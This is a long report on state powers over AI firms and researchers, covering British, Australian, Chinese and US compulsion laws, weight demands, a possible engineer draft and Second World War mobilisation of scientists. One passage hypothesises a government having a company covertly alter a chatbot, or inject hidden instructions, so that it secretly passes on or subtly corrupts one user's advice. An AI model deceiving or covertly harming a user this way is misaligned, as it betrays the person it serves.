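Under Section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice. The notice requires the operator to maintain the ability to help officials who later bring a warrant, and can require it to remove encryption it has applied itself. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve the notice first. The Act's definition of an operator includes foreign companies and services that store messages, so a company that keeps British users' conversations with a chatbot could well be one. The operator and its staff need the minister's permission to reveal that a notice exists.

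Apple received a British government order concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for iCloud accounts on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read those accounts or hand over their contents in readable form. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature in Britain and began a legal challenge to the order. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case out of the published court list.

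The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) heard the latest dispute over secrecy on 17 September in three parts: one open to the public, one open to Apple but not to the campaign groups that had brought a parallel case, and one attended only by the government and a barrister who argued for the interests of the absent claimants. On 19 November the judges rejected the claim that confirming the notice would harm national security, and stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, noted that this ended almost two years of official refusal to acknowledge the notice.

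The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice was lawful, and the notice's contents remain secret. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Users outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of 21 November. Apple could limit the damage because Britain is one market among many. A foreign AI company might likewise withdraw a product from Britain rather than weaken it everywhere, but a company based in London would find that much harder.

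### Can Australia secretly bind an employee?

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 gives the government three ways to get technical help from providers. Agencies can issue a technical assistance request, which is voluntary, or a technical assistance notice, which compels a provider to give help it can already give. The attorney-general, with the communications minister's approval, can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a provider to build something new. The law covers companies that write software for online services with users in Australia, so it would probably apply to a foreign AI developer.

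When the bill passed, many programmers feared that an agency could order an engineer to insert a secret flaw without telling the company. The government denied this, saying that agencies serve notices on the provider and not on an employee as an employee. The fear had some basis, because the Act's definition of a provider refers to a "person" and has to include people who run a business alone. In 2020 James Renwick, then the independent monitor of Australia's security laws, recommended that the Act explicitly exclude employees. The secrecy rules do bind employees personally, and an employee who reveals a notice without permission can go to prison for up to five years. The Act allows disclosure to lawyers and to colleagues who need to know in order to comply.

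Another part of the same Act comes closer to what the programmers feared. It let the attorney-general, at the request of the domestic intelligence agency ASIO, order a specified person to help the agency get into a computer covered by a warrant. That person can be a system administrator or an employee of the computer's owner, and can also face up to five years in prison for refusing. Australia can therefore place a personal duty on an individual to provide access to data, but not to redesign their employer's product.

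Unusually, the Act also bars notices that would make a provider build a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology rather than one introduced only into a particular target's device or account. A provider can ask for two assessors, a technical expert and a retired senior judge, to decide whether a capability notice would break this rule.

### Secret inventions and nuclear data

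Besides making people hand over information, governments can forbid them to share their own discoveries. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can have the patent office impose a secrecy order on a patent application if publication would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely, and several thousand are usually in force. While an order is in force, the inventor cannot get a patent but may claim compensation, and risks up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. Whether such orders slow later invention is an empirical question, covered later with the productivity of compelled experts.

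An AI company can mostly avoid this law by not applying for patents, and companies usually keep model weights and training recipes as trade secrets anyway. Ordinary classification does not cover them either, because it applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A defence contract, however, can bring a company's work under government control.

Nuclear information is the exception. The Atomic Energy Act treats data about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel as "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it. People call it "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even in private work without government money. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the article's author had used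 unclassified sources. Others then published similar material and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

A general AI model might assemble a weapon design from public physics, which could test the rule in a new way. Under the statute's wording, the design could be restricted data, and so could the model's weights. No such rule covers AI research in general. If Congress created one for, say, new training methods, researchers might need clearances to discuss their own ideas, and a company would have to exclude many of its foreign staff from work they had started. Such a law would have the same effect as the sixth demand, an order to keep silent, but would apply automatically.

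### A copy of the weights, or a covert change

| Law | Who may receive an order | What they owe | Judicial review | May they disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: National Intelligence Law | Any organisation or citizen | "Necessary" support, assistance and cooperation | None in the law | No |
| US: Section 702 | Communications and storage providers, and their staff | Help with collecting foreign targets' communications | A court approves the programme yearly; providers can challenge directives | No, but they may publish the number of orders in broad ranges |
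| Britain: capability notice | Telecommunications operators, including foreign ones | The ability to carry out later warrants | A judicial commissioner approves; a tribunal hears claims | Only with the minister's permission |
| Australia: assistance and capability notices | Communications providers and their suppliers | Existing help or a new capability, but no systemic weakness | No judge approves beforehand; courts can review afterwards | Only for limited purposes, such as legal advice |

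The broad reading of Article 7 would cover a Chinese intelligence agency's request for a copy of a company's unreleased model. Even a company that preferred Daum's reading would consider the risk to its licences before refusing. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and the agency could get those without asking.

Section 702 is a poor fit for demanding an American company's own model weights, because they are not a foreign target's communications. It could apply to a foreign AI company that stores its weights with an American cloud provider, since agencies can already demand files that a target keeps in the cloud, and a foreign company can be a target. Nobody has publicly tested this with model weights, but a European or Chinese laboratory would be unwise to assume that the law excludes its weights. British officials with a capability notice would still need a warrant that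 covered the weights. Australia's law lets agencies demand "technical information", which could arguably include weights if the agency could show that it needed them for an investigation and that the demand was proportionate.

An agency might, for example, want a company to secretly change a chatbot so that it passes on everything one foreign official types into it. This would be a form of wiretapping, which is what the American, British and Australian laws are for. It is less clear how much engineering work a government can demand for it. In 2017 US intelligence officials told Senator Wyden that they did not need a court's approval before directing a provider to give technical assistance, but that they had never sought an order forcing one to alter its encryption.

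The agency might instead want the chatbot to give that official slightly bad advice. Section 702 does not cover this, because giving bad advice does not collect information, and a British notice has the same limitation. Australia's list of possible assistance includes modifying or replacing a service, which more clearly supports a targeted change, though the agency would still have to tie the change to one of its legal functions. Nothing in the text of China's laws clearly rules it out.

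Hiding behaviour in the weights that all customers use would be the most dangerous change. It looks like the clearest case of a systemic weakness, which Australian law bans more explicitly than American or British law does. But an agency would seldom need to change every customer's model. The company could instead send one user's requests to an altered copy, or add hidden instructions to that user's conversations. The user would probably not notice. The company's engineers might, and any who had not been told about it would treat the altered copy as a fault and try to fix it.

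## Can a government order individual researchers to work?

As of early December 2026, the US government has no general power to make a civilian researcher work on an AI model. It can give the company an order, but the company's engineers can resign rather than carry it out. Officials' existing powers over individual researchers mostly let them prohibit certain work and don't let them compel any. The safest way for Congress to change this would be to draft engineers into the armed forces, as it did with doctors in 1950. Britain told civilians where to work in the Second World War, but a US national service bill failed in 1945, so American courts never had to rule on such a law.

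### When the company has an order and the staff leave

The priority power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) covers contracts "other than contracts of employment". That exclusion was in the U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) and remains in the U.S. Code. Officials can therefore use this power to make a company accept a contract, but not to make an engineer take or keep a job.

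The government might try two ways around the exclusion. First, it could send a rated order to a self-employed consultant, since the Act defines a "person" to include an individual and a consultant's contract for services is not a contract of employment. Second, it could rely on the allocation clause, which covers "services" without the exclusion found in the priority clause. But it is hard to believe that Congress meant to allow labour conscription when it added the word "services" in 1991, and a court could avoid the constitutional problem by reading the word to mean services that companies sell.

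Suppose the Pentagon orders a special version of a model for delivery in 90 days, and 30 of the 40 engineers the company assigns to the order resign in the first week. The company will probably miss the date, but that alone is not a crime, because the Act punishes only someone who "willfully fails to perform". The company would have to tell the Pentagon about the delay, explain it and give a new date. It should also try to hire replacements.

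The government could still ask a court for an injunction. A judge might order the company to move engineers over from commercial work, but those engineers could resign too. The company's position would be much worse if managers had encouraged the resignations, because the failure would then look deliberate. The company could also face a contract claim. The standard list of excuses for delay in federal contracts includes strikes but not resignations, so the company would have to show that the departures were beyond its control and not its fault.

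American law treats a strike differently from a resignation. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, the government can ask a court for an injunction suspending a strike for up to 80 days if the strike affects a large part of an industry and endangers national health or safety. But the Act doesn't require an individual employee to work without consent. Thirty engineers who stopped work together to change company policy might therefore face an injunction, but they would not if they really quit.

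Mass resignations over military work are plausible, though nobody knows how many people would leave. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to label objects in drone footage, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). Google later let the contract expire. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that on the day of Hegseth's deadline in February 2026, two coalitions that included workers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urged their employers to refuse similar demands. Fortune's *In its fight with the Pentagon Anthropic confronts one of the biggest* (2026) mentioned speculation that some Anthropic staff would resign if the company gave in, but it didn't give in, so this was never tested. Signing a letter is much easier than giving up a salary and shares,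 and an engineer who would resign over a contract dispute might stay during an invasion.

### What counts as involuntary servitude?

A law that closed the gap by ordering engineers to work would have to comply with the Thirteenth Amendment, which has banned slavery and involuntary servitude since 1865, except as punishment for a crime. The amendment binds private employers as well as governments.

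The Supreme Court worked out much of the Thirteenth Amendment's meaning in cases about peonage, in which employers used force or the law to make people work off a debt. The Constitution Annotated (2022) describes how some Southern states wrote the practice into law after the Civil War. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker, had signed up for a year's work, taken a $15 advance and left after little more than a month. Alabama law treated leaving without repaying the advance as evidence of criminal fraud. The Court struck the law down because a state can't make someone work off a debt by threatening to prosecute them for leaving. A law that imprisoned an AI researcher for leaving without repaying a signing bonus would probably be struck down for the same reason, though the company could still sue to recover the money.

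*Pollock v. Williams* (1944) struck down a similar Florida law in a case over a $5 advance. Justice Jackson wrote that a worker's defence against bad pay, hours or treatment is "the right to change employers". He reasoned that this right also protects workers who stay, because an employer whose workers can't leave has little incentive to improve conditions. The same argument would apply to an engineer worried about an unsafe model, though Jackson was writing about farm labour.

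*United States v. Kozminski* (1988) concerned two men with intellectual disabilities who had worked long hours on a Michigan dairy farm, eventually without pay. The Court held that involuntary servitude under federal criminal law meant work compelled by physical force, legal coercion or threats of either, but not by purely psychological pressure. Under this definition, a threat to imprison an engineer for resigning is coercion, but a company's threat to fire the engineer is not. Congress later widened the criminal law on forced labour.

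The Court has also recognised exceptions to the Thirteenth Amendment for duties that people owe to the state. In *Butler v. Perry* (1916), it upheld a Florida law that required able-bodied men aged 21 to 45 to work on the roads for six days a year, send a substitute or pay $3. The Court reasoned that the amendment was meant to end slavery and similar forced labour, not familiar public duties such as jury and military service.

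Two years later, the *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918) upheld the military draft. The Court rejected the Thirteenth Amendment objection in a single sentence, which Chan Robles' *Situations in Which the Amendment Is Inapplicable* reproduces in full. The justices could not conceive how a citizen's "supreme and noble duty" to defend the nation could be involuntary servitude, and called the objection "refuted by its mere statement". The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, reasonably calls this analysis "extraordinarily weak", but lower courts must follow the decision. The Court's sentence refers to a war declared by Congress, but it has never squarely decided whether a draft requires a declaration of war, though it treated the power to conscript as beyond question during the undeclared war in Vietnam.

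### Could Congress conscript civilians?

None of these cases decides whether Congress could order a software engineer to spend two years at an AI company during an emergency. The government would start with *Butler*, which shows that civilian work can be a public duty. It would add that conscientious objectors, people whose beliefs forbid them to fight, have long had to do civilian work instead of military service, and that lower courts have upheld this requirement. *Civic Duties and Cultural Change*, an article in the California Law Review, supports the general point by describing a tradition of civic obligation in American law that is as robust as the tradition of rights.

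The engineer would answer that six days of road work, which a person could avoid by paying $3, is very different from two years of skilled work for a company that profits from it. The objectors' work also replaced military service that Congress could clearly demand. The Volokh Conspiracy (2018) also argues against compulsory national service, because the Constitution lets Congress raise armies but gives it no similar power to conscript civilians. The government would reply that Congress may do what is necessary to carry out its war powers.

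The engineer has the better case against any order given in peacetime and any order to work for a private firm. The government's chances would improve in a major war if the law covered public work, applied to people in general and had a short time limit. Judges have seldom wanted to obstruct a war effort, and the one-sentence ruling of 1918 shows that they may side with the government after little argument.

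President Truman tried to avoid the problem by drafting strikers into the military. On 25 May 1946, during a national rail strike, he asked Congress for the power to do this in industries the government had seized. The strike ended while he was speaking. The House passed his bill that day by 306 votes to 13, but the Senate removed the draft provision. The episode suggests that a frightened legislature could approve such a law within hours, but might also reconsider.

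### The doctor draft

Congress had more success with doctors. The Doctors Draft Act became law on 9 September 1950, the day after the DPA, when the armed forces were short of medical staff for the Korean War. It let the president call up men in medical, dental and related professions until they were about 50, far beyond the ordinary draft age. The call-up started with men who had served little or not at all after studying at government expense or avoiding service in the Second World War to finish their training.

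The Truman Library's *Prescribing or Amending Portions of the Selective Service Regulations* describes a system in which doctors registered, local boards classified them, and the secretary of defense issued "special calls" for the professions he needed. Many doctors volunteered before their call came because volunteers could get better terms. From 1954, the Berry Plan also let young doctors commit to serving after they finished their specialist training. The draft therefore supplied doctors who were formally volunteers but might never have joined without it.

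*Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953) concerned what the army owed a professional it had drafted. The army called up Dr. Orloff, a psychiatrist, under the 1950 law. After he declined to answer questions about Communist Party membership, the army refused to make him an officer and used him as a laboratory technician. He asked the courts to release him unless the army gave him a commission and a doctor's duties.

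By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the army was using him as a doctor, and the government had conceded that people drafted for a profession should work in it. But the Court held that he had no right to a commission. It also would not supervise his particular duties, because "judges are not given the task of running the Army". A drafted machine-learning engineer could probably object to driving a truck for two years, but probably could not object to working on a targeting model because they would rather defend hospitals against hackers.

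### Plans for other skills

Congress ordered a standby plan for another medical draft in 1987, according to medicaldraft.info. The plan, described in the Selective Service System's *Return to the Draft*, would cover men and women aged 20 to 45 in more than 60 health fields, a pool of 3.4 million people. Draftees would need little training, and the system would defer anyone whose absence would seriously harm their community. Congress would have to pass a law before the plan could take effect.

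No law authorizes an equivalent plan for engineers, but the Selective Service System, the agency that would run a draft, has rehearsed one. Responsible Statecraft's *Selective Service war gaming a 'special skills' draft* describes a January 2026 exercise in which a Chinese blockade of Taiwan escalates into war. The first people drafted could include computer network technicians, cybersecurity specialists and robotics operators, along with welders and divers. The published list does not mention AI researchers. A retired army officer thought the listed skills looked like those needed to expand the navy.

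Congress asked the National Commission on Military, National, and Public Service to consider drafting people with critical skills, including cyber skills, regardless of age or sex. The commissioners voted the idea down. One thought it would be politically harder to pass than a draft affecting all young men equally, and another doubted it would be fair. In their 2020 report, they preferred voluntary arrangements, such as a reserve for people with critical skills. CNAS, a defence think tank, nonetheless advised planners in 2024 to consider that older, more skilled conscripts might be more useful in a future war.

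A skills draft spreads the burden unfairly, since it penalizes people for having learned something useful. The argument for one is that a random draft may send thousands of people to a war that needs a few hundred specialists. The medical plan suggests that Congress will accept this argument for a profession with an obvious wartime role, but Congress has never seriously debated it for engineers.

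### The draft in December 2026

The US currently has no draft. The president's authority to induct new draftees ended in 1973, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Selective Service System and Draft Registration* (2020) explains. Men must still be registered from age 18, and a law signed in December 2025 makes the Selective Service System responsible for registering them, using federal data. CNN reported that the law passed with bipartisan support, months before the war with Iran drew attention to it.

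The Selective Service System promised in its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) to have automatic registration working by December 2026. But the agency withdrew its proposed rules from White House review on 23 July, according to Hasbrouck's *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for ‘Automatic’ Draft Registration* (2026). Hasbrouck, who went to prison in the 1980s for organising resistance to registration, thinks the White House wanted to avoid attention to the draft during an unpopular war. Neither the White House nor the agency had explained the withdrawal. COMD's *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft* (2026), a leaflet from opponents of the draft, said the agency had still published no details as of 27 November, about three weeks before the legal deadline.

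Registration would not by itself bring back conscription. The agency's budget request includes a clause forbidding it to use the money to induct anyone. In War Room's *Beyond the Selective Service Myths*, Kuzminski, an expert on the draft, expects that bringing back the draft would take enormous political capital and happen only under an existential threat.

### Drafting a machine-learning engineer

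If Congress restored the president's power to induct people under the existing rules, the U.S. Code's *Military Selective Service* (2015) would make men liable for induction from eighteen and a half until they turn 26, with some exceptions for men who have had deferments. It exempts foreigners on temporary visas, including the H-1B and O-1 visas that many AI researchers hold, but not permanent residents.

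A hypothetical AI company has 1,000 researchers and engineers. Of these, 120 are under 26, and 80 of the 120 are men. If 30 of those men hold temporary visas, the draft can reach only the other 50, or 5% of the technical staff. They are also the least experienced. The agency would choose among them by lottery, starting with men who turn 20 that year. The ordinary draft is therefore almost useless for getting AI researchers, and Congress would need to pass a new law modelled on the medical plan.

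A law compelling AI researchers to work would have to define the profession. Doctors are licensed, so the state already has a record of them, but no one needs a licence to train a neural network. If Congress defined researchers by job title, companies would change the titles. If it defined them by degree, the law would cover thousands of people who have never trained a large model and miss some of the best engineers, who have no relevant degree. Officials might have to require companies to report who had worked on their largest training runs.

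Fair selection could also make it hard for an agency to get particular people. Suppose 30,000 people fit the definition and the Pentagon calls 3,000 of them by lottery. Each person has a one-in-ten chance of being called, so the Pentagon could expect to get about one of twelve engineers it wanted. To get all twelve, it would have to call nearly everyone or abandon the lottery. Calling people by name would expose officials to the accusation that they were using the draft to punish those people or their employer.

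Congress would then have to settle the exemptions:

- **Health.** The military examines every draftee. Asthma or a psychiatric history that doesn't matter in an office can disqualify a soldier, so Congress might want looser standards for people who would work at a desk.
- **Conscience.** An objector must oppose war in any form. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Gillette v. United States* (1971) that opposing one particular war is not enough. An engineer who objected only to autonomous weapons would therefore fail, while a pacifist could do civilian work instead.
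- **Nationality.** Congress could try to remove the exemption for temporary visa holders, but they could leave the country, and treaties protect some foreigners from conscription. The United States might drive away the people it wanted to keep.

The Selective Service System aims to deliver the first draftees within 193 days of a crisis and a change in the law. The existing statute also requires at least 12 weeks of military training, bringing the total to 277 days, or about nine months. Congress could shorten the training for specialists, but a skills draft would still be of little use in a cyberattack that lasted a few weeks.

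Once inducted, the engineer would be under military law. The current term of service is 24 months. A court-martial can imprison a member of the army for the crimes of refusing a lawful order or leaving without permission. The army decides where its members work, but the present statute requires it to assign draftees to "stations or units" of the armed forces. Sending engineers back to their old jobs at a private company would therefore probably mean setting up a military unit there or changing the law. The engineer would then have a strong argument that this was civilian conscription, despite the engineer's military status.

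A government could also use the threat of the draft to keep engineers in their jobs, without calling up many of them. During the Cold War, men in important civilian jobs could get an occupational deferment, which they might lose if they left. A 1965 Selective Service memorandum described such pressure as "the American or indirect way" of achieving what other countries did by direct order. President Nixon stopped new occupational deferments in 1970. A future government might exempt AI engineers from the draft for as long as they stayed on an approved project. The engineers could still resign, but they would risk losing the exemption.

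### Jobs and technology that are off limits

A government has much more power to stop researchers from helping a rival than to make them work. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted the help that "US persons" could give to advanced chipmaking in China without a licence. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, as well as anyone in the United States. These people could break the law by supplying or servicing equipment for a covered Chinese factory, even if every part came from outside the United States.

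ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, responded immediately by telling its US employees to stop serving customers in China until further notice. The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Those whose work fell under the rule had to stop, get a licence or give up their American status. In 2023 the department exempted many individuals working for companies based in the United States or allied countries, which focused the rule more on people working for Chinese firms.

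The rule doesn't force anyone to work, so the Thirteenth Amendment offers no defence against it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department applied the same approach to AI, warning that US persons might need a licence to support the training of an AI model for a Chinese company if they knew the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A broader rule could forbid Americans to help any Chinese frontier AI company, although the department would need legal authority for a rule with no military connection.

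Under the deemed export rule, a company may need a licence to show certain technical documents to a foreign employee. In June 2026 the rule kept some of Anthropic's staff from using models they had helped to build. Removing part of the team that made a model would be a foolish way to speed up progress on it. The rule makes more sense if the main fear is espionage, though it excludes people by nationality, whether or not they are a risk.

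Visas give both employers and officials leverage over foreign researchers. An H-1B worker who resigns generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The worker is free to quit, but quitting can mean moving a family abroad. An engineer on an H-1B who objects to a military contract therefore takes a bigger risk than an American colleague who does the same.

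A security clearance helps the government keep a researcher from revealing secrets, but does little to keep them working, because they can still resign. People with clearances must report foreign travel, and their duty to keep secrets continues after they leave. The government can also end someone's career in classified work by withdrawing their clearance, and under *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts will rarely second-guess that decision.

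The United States has no routine equivalent of China's exit restrictions on AI founders, but it can revoke an individual's passport. It did so with Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's operatives abroad, and the Supreme Court upheld the revocation in *Haig v. Agee* (1981). The government would have a much weaker case against a researcher who had merely accepted a job in another country.

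### Reserves and direct commissions

The government can also recruit experts before a crisis. The 1950 DPA let the president employ "persons of outstanding experience and ability" without a salary, while covering their travel and up to $15 a day in expenses. He could exempt them from several conflict-of-interest laws, so an executive could join the government and keep their company pay. This arrangement is fast, but it lets someone write rules for an industry while still working for one of its firms.

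A later amendment to the Defense Production Act (DPA) provided for an executive reserve, whose members train in peacetime to take government posts in an emergency. President Obama formally renewed this body, the National Defense Executive Reserve, in 2012, but it has been largely dormant for decades. Adding an AI unit to it could give the government a list of people with clearances who already knew the agencies they would join. The reserve's legal basis is in the temporary part of the DPA, which lapses unless Congress renews it.

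A direct commission lets an expert become an officer without the usual military career. In June 2025 the US Army gave four technology executives the rank of lieutenant colonel in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. The army expected each of them to serve about 120 hours a year. Three of them worked for companies with defence contracts or partnerships, so conflicts of interest were an obvious concern. The unit was better suited to giving advice than to research, because three weeks of work a year is too little to train a frontier model.

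The army could use the same method to build a reserve of working engineers who had agreed in advance to serve. They would be agreeing to more than part-time work, because the president can call up as many as a million members of the Ready Reserve for up to 24 months in a national emergency, whether or not they still want to serve. The president can also suspend the rules that would let them leave.

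## How were scientists mobilised in the Second World War?

The United States and Britain got most of their wartime scientists through contracts and appeals. Both countries also had a draft, which made laboratory jobs attractive to young men who might otherwise have gone into the infantry. Compulsion therefore fell mainly on junior people. The senior scientists who ran the radar and atomic bomb projects had little to fear from the draft, and they bargained with the government over the terms of their work.

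### Research under contract

In June 1940, as France was falling, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, proposed to President Roosevelt that civilian scientists start work on new weapons. Roosevelt set up the National Defense Research Committee that month and put Bush in charge. A year later he placed it inside a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) counts over 2,500 OSRD contracts and $536 million of research spending, or nearly $8 billion in 2020 dollars. Annual spending rose from $6.2 million in the first year to $142.5 million in the third.

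Bush's committee decided at the start to contract research out, so most scientists stayed on the payroll of a university or firm. A contractor agreed to investigate a problem and report by a certain date, but the government did not prescribe the method. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, and the agency extended them if the work was going well. The agency could review a proposal within a week, and contractors usually started work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing the contract.

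The official principle was "no gain, no loss", but the agency paid generously for overheads. At first it paid universities an extra 50% of a project's labour costs, and companies an extra 100%. After the war, OSRD accountants found that about half of the largest contractors had received too much for overheads and only a tenth too little.

Patents caused more trouble. The first contracts let the committee alone decide who would own any invention, and several firms refused to sign. They objected that the government wanted them to "take their best men off their own problems" at cost, and might then license the results to their competitors. The committee gave way after long negotiations. Under the new clause, the contractor had the first right to patent an invention, and the government got an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use it for national defence, though the committee had wanted one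 for all government purposes.

The government did keep the presumption of ownership for itself in medicine and at the big university laboratories for radar and rockets. Contracts for atomic research began with the clause that favoured contractors, but the agency switched them to the stricter one when a bomb began to look possible. An AI company could expect roughly the same treatment. Officials may let it keep ownership of an ordinary model but want much more control over one that could decide a war.

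By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD research had involved 78% of the country's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists, judging by a standard directory of scientists. Gross and Sampat attribute this participation mainly to a volunteer spirit and the belief that a common enemy had to be beaten. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies, wrote afterwards that "human beings outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle".

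### The National Roster and the draft

The government also tried to list everyone with useful training. In the summer of 1940 it started the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel, under the psychologist Leonard Carmichael. The Roster sent questionnaires through professional societies and put the answers on punched cards, so clerks could search for, say, a chemist who read Russian. It could suggest names to employers but had no power to assign anyone.

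Bush's committee relied more on people its members already knew than on the national card index. It also surveyed universities about their staff, facilities and current research, and kept the results in a separate list that insiders called "the Bible". In a small field, a few well-connected people could find the best researchers faster than someone searching a card index, and the same is probably true of frontier AI today.

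The draft did more than the Roster to keep scientists at work. More than 10 million American men were conscripted, but an employer could ask a local draft board to defer a man whose work was essential. An OSRD office handled deferments for its own staff and its contractors' employees. The deferment depended on the job, so a 25-year-old physicist who had volunteered for radar work risked being sent into the army if he left. After 1942 the army stopped drafting men over 38, so this threat did not apply to most of the scientists in charge. Nobody knows how many of the younger men would have come without the draft.

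### Recruiting for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, grew out of about 100 contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The army later took over the work. At its peak the project employed nearly 130,000 people, most of them construction and plant workers.

Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, recruited its scientists largely in person. He could tell them little about the work until they had agreed to come. Many had already worked for Vannevar Bush, the head of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). According to *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021), many leaders of the explosives research came from OSRD and its projects or were recommended by its leaders.

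General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, originally wanted the Los Alamos scientists to become army officers. Oppenheimer was willing, but the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected that scientists could not work properly under military rank. Groves agreed to start with a civilian laboratory run by the University of California and to put the staff in uniform later, but he never did. Bacher's acceptance letter had also served as his resignation, effective on the day the laboratory became military.

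Los Alamos paid civilian scientists roughly what they had earned before, with an adjustment for professors whose university salaries covered only part of the year. They lived behind a fence, censors read their mail, and they needed permission to travel. They could resign, but they still had to keep the project's secrets.

In late 1942 Groves also had to persuade a company, the chemical manufacturer Du Pont, to build and run the plants that would make plutonium. Its managers were reluctant because the physics was outside their experience and an accident might be catastrophic. Critics had also called the company a merchant of death and accused it of profiteering from the First World War, when it sold explosives.

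The 1940 draft law let the president impose orders on manufacturers and seize the plants of those that refused. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, instead appealed to Du Pont's president, Walter Carpenter, to take on plutonium production. Carpenter agreed on the condition that the government cover the company's costs and indemnify it against the hazards. Du Pont would take no patents and would leave the atomic business after the war. Its fee was one dollar, because the law required some payment.

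Du Pont had refused to profit from the work, so its low fee does not show that the government forced it to take part. Still, both sides knew what the government could do to a company that refused in wartime. The indemnity probably mattered more to Du Pont than the fee.

Ordinary workers faced more formal limits. From 1943, War Manpower Commission rules generally barred anyone who left an essential job without a "statement of availability" from starting another for a set period, commonly 60 days. Workers could still quit, because the rules bound the next employer. Despite these limits, construction workers left Hanford, Du Pont's remote site in Washington State, in large numbers.

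### The Special Engineer Detachment

By 1943 the Manhattan Project was short of technicians and junior scientists, and the draft was taking the men who could do these jobs. On 22 May the army created the Special Engineer Detachment (SED) to get some of them back. It searched its ranks for soldiers with some scientific education or a skill such as machining, and ordered them to the project's sites. Some had worked on the bomb as civilians until their deferments ran out, and returned to similar work in uniform.

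The first soldiers of the Special Engineer Detachment (SED) reached Los Alamos in October 1943, and about 1,800 worked there by August 1945. They probably made up between a third and a half of the laboratory's workforce, depending on which other staff are counted. The whole detachment had 6,032 members in December 1945, less than 5% of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. The army therefore depended on drafted specialists much more at Los Alamos than at the production sites.

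These soldiers had much less freedom than the civilians beside them. A soldier who walked off the job faced a court-martial. A private earned $50 a month, slept in barracks and could not bring his wife to live on the site. The men had to do morning exercises after working late in the laboratory, until the chemist George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives work, complained. One of the soldiers, Val Fitch, helped to build timing equipment and later won a Nobel Prize in Physics.

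The army's Special Engineer Detachment is the closest American precedent for drafting machine-learning engineers. Its draftees remained soldiers while working in a civilian-run laboratory. But the army could fill the detachment only because it had already conscripted millions of men and could search among them for technical skills. The army also never tried to build the bomb with conscripts alone, and the detachment's soldiers worked under civilian scientists who had chosen to be there.

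### How often did Britain direct scientists?

On paper, the British government had broad powers to compel scientists to work. Defence Regulation 58A of May 1940 let officials direct anyone to "perform such services in the United Kingdom as they are capable of performing", as the labour minister, Ernest Bevin, told Parliament (Hansard, 1941). Officials could therefore order a physicist to join a particular laboratory, and a physicist who refused could be prosecuted.

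The system for scientists was voluntary at first. After the Munich crisis of 1938, the Ministry of Labour opened a Central Register of people with professional and scientific qualifications. A. V. Hill, a physiologist and secretary of the Royal Society, had universities list their scientific staff and students, which produced some 7,000 names according to the International Churchill Society (2022). In March 1940 Viscount Leverhulme could still tell the House of Lords that the register had an "entirely voluntary character" (Hansard, 1940), meaning that nobody had to join it or take a job through it.

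That changed in July, when the ministry ordered chemists, physicists, engineers and quantity surveyors to register. According to Bevin's figures in Hansard (1944), the orders had led to over 135,000 registrations by 1944, and nearly 40,000 people in other professions had signed up voluntarily.

The Register worked badly at first. According to *Manpower*, the official history of Britain's wartime labour policy (Parker, 1957), the clerks knew industrial trades but could not judge a scientist's qualifications. The forms did not record salary, so a manager earning £5,000 a year looked the same as one earning £500. In September 1940 the ministry hired technical officers who understood the work. They visited firms, talked to scientists and their employers, and often arranged transfers by agreement.

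Hansard's *Central Register* reports that the Register had placed 13,172 people in work of national importance by May 1941. By the end of July, the ministry had issued only 2,943 directions to workers of every kind. Parker gives no separate count of directions to scientists, but even if every direction had gone to someone on the Register, directions would account for less than a quarter of its placements.

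The ministry used direction much more from 1942. It had issued 1,086,698 directions by the middle of 1945, but 762,041 of them sent men to building and civil engineering, where projects kept moving. Parker thought the rest were surprisingly few for such a large redistribution of workers. Most people took the job they were offered, many probably because they knew that officials could order them to. The number of directions is therefore a poor measure of compulsion, though for scientists it does show that the ministry seldom needed to turn a request into an order.

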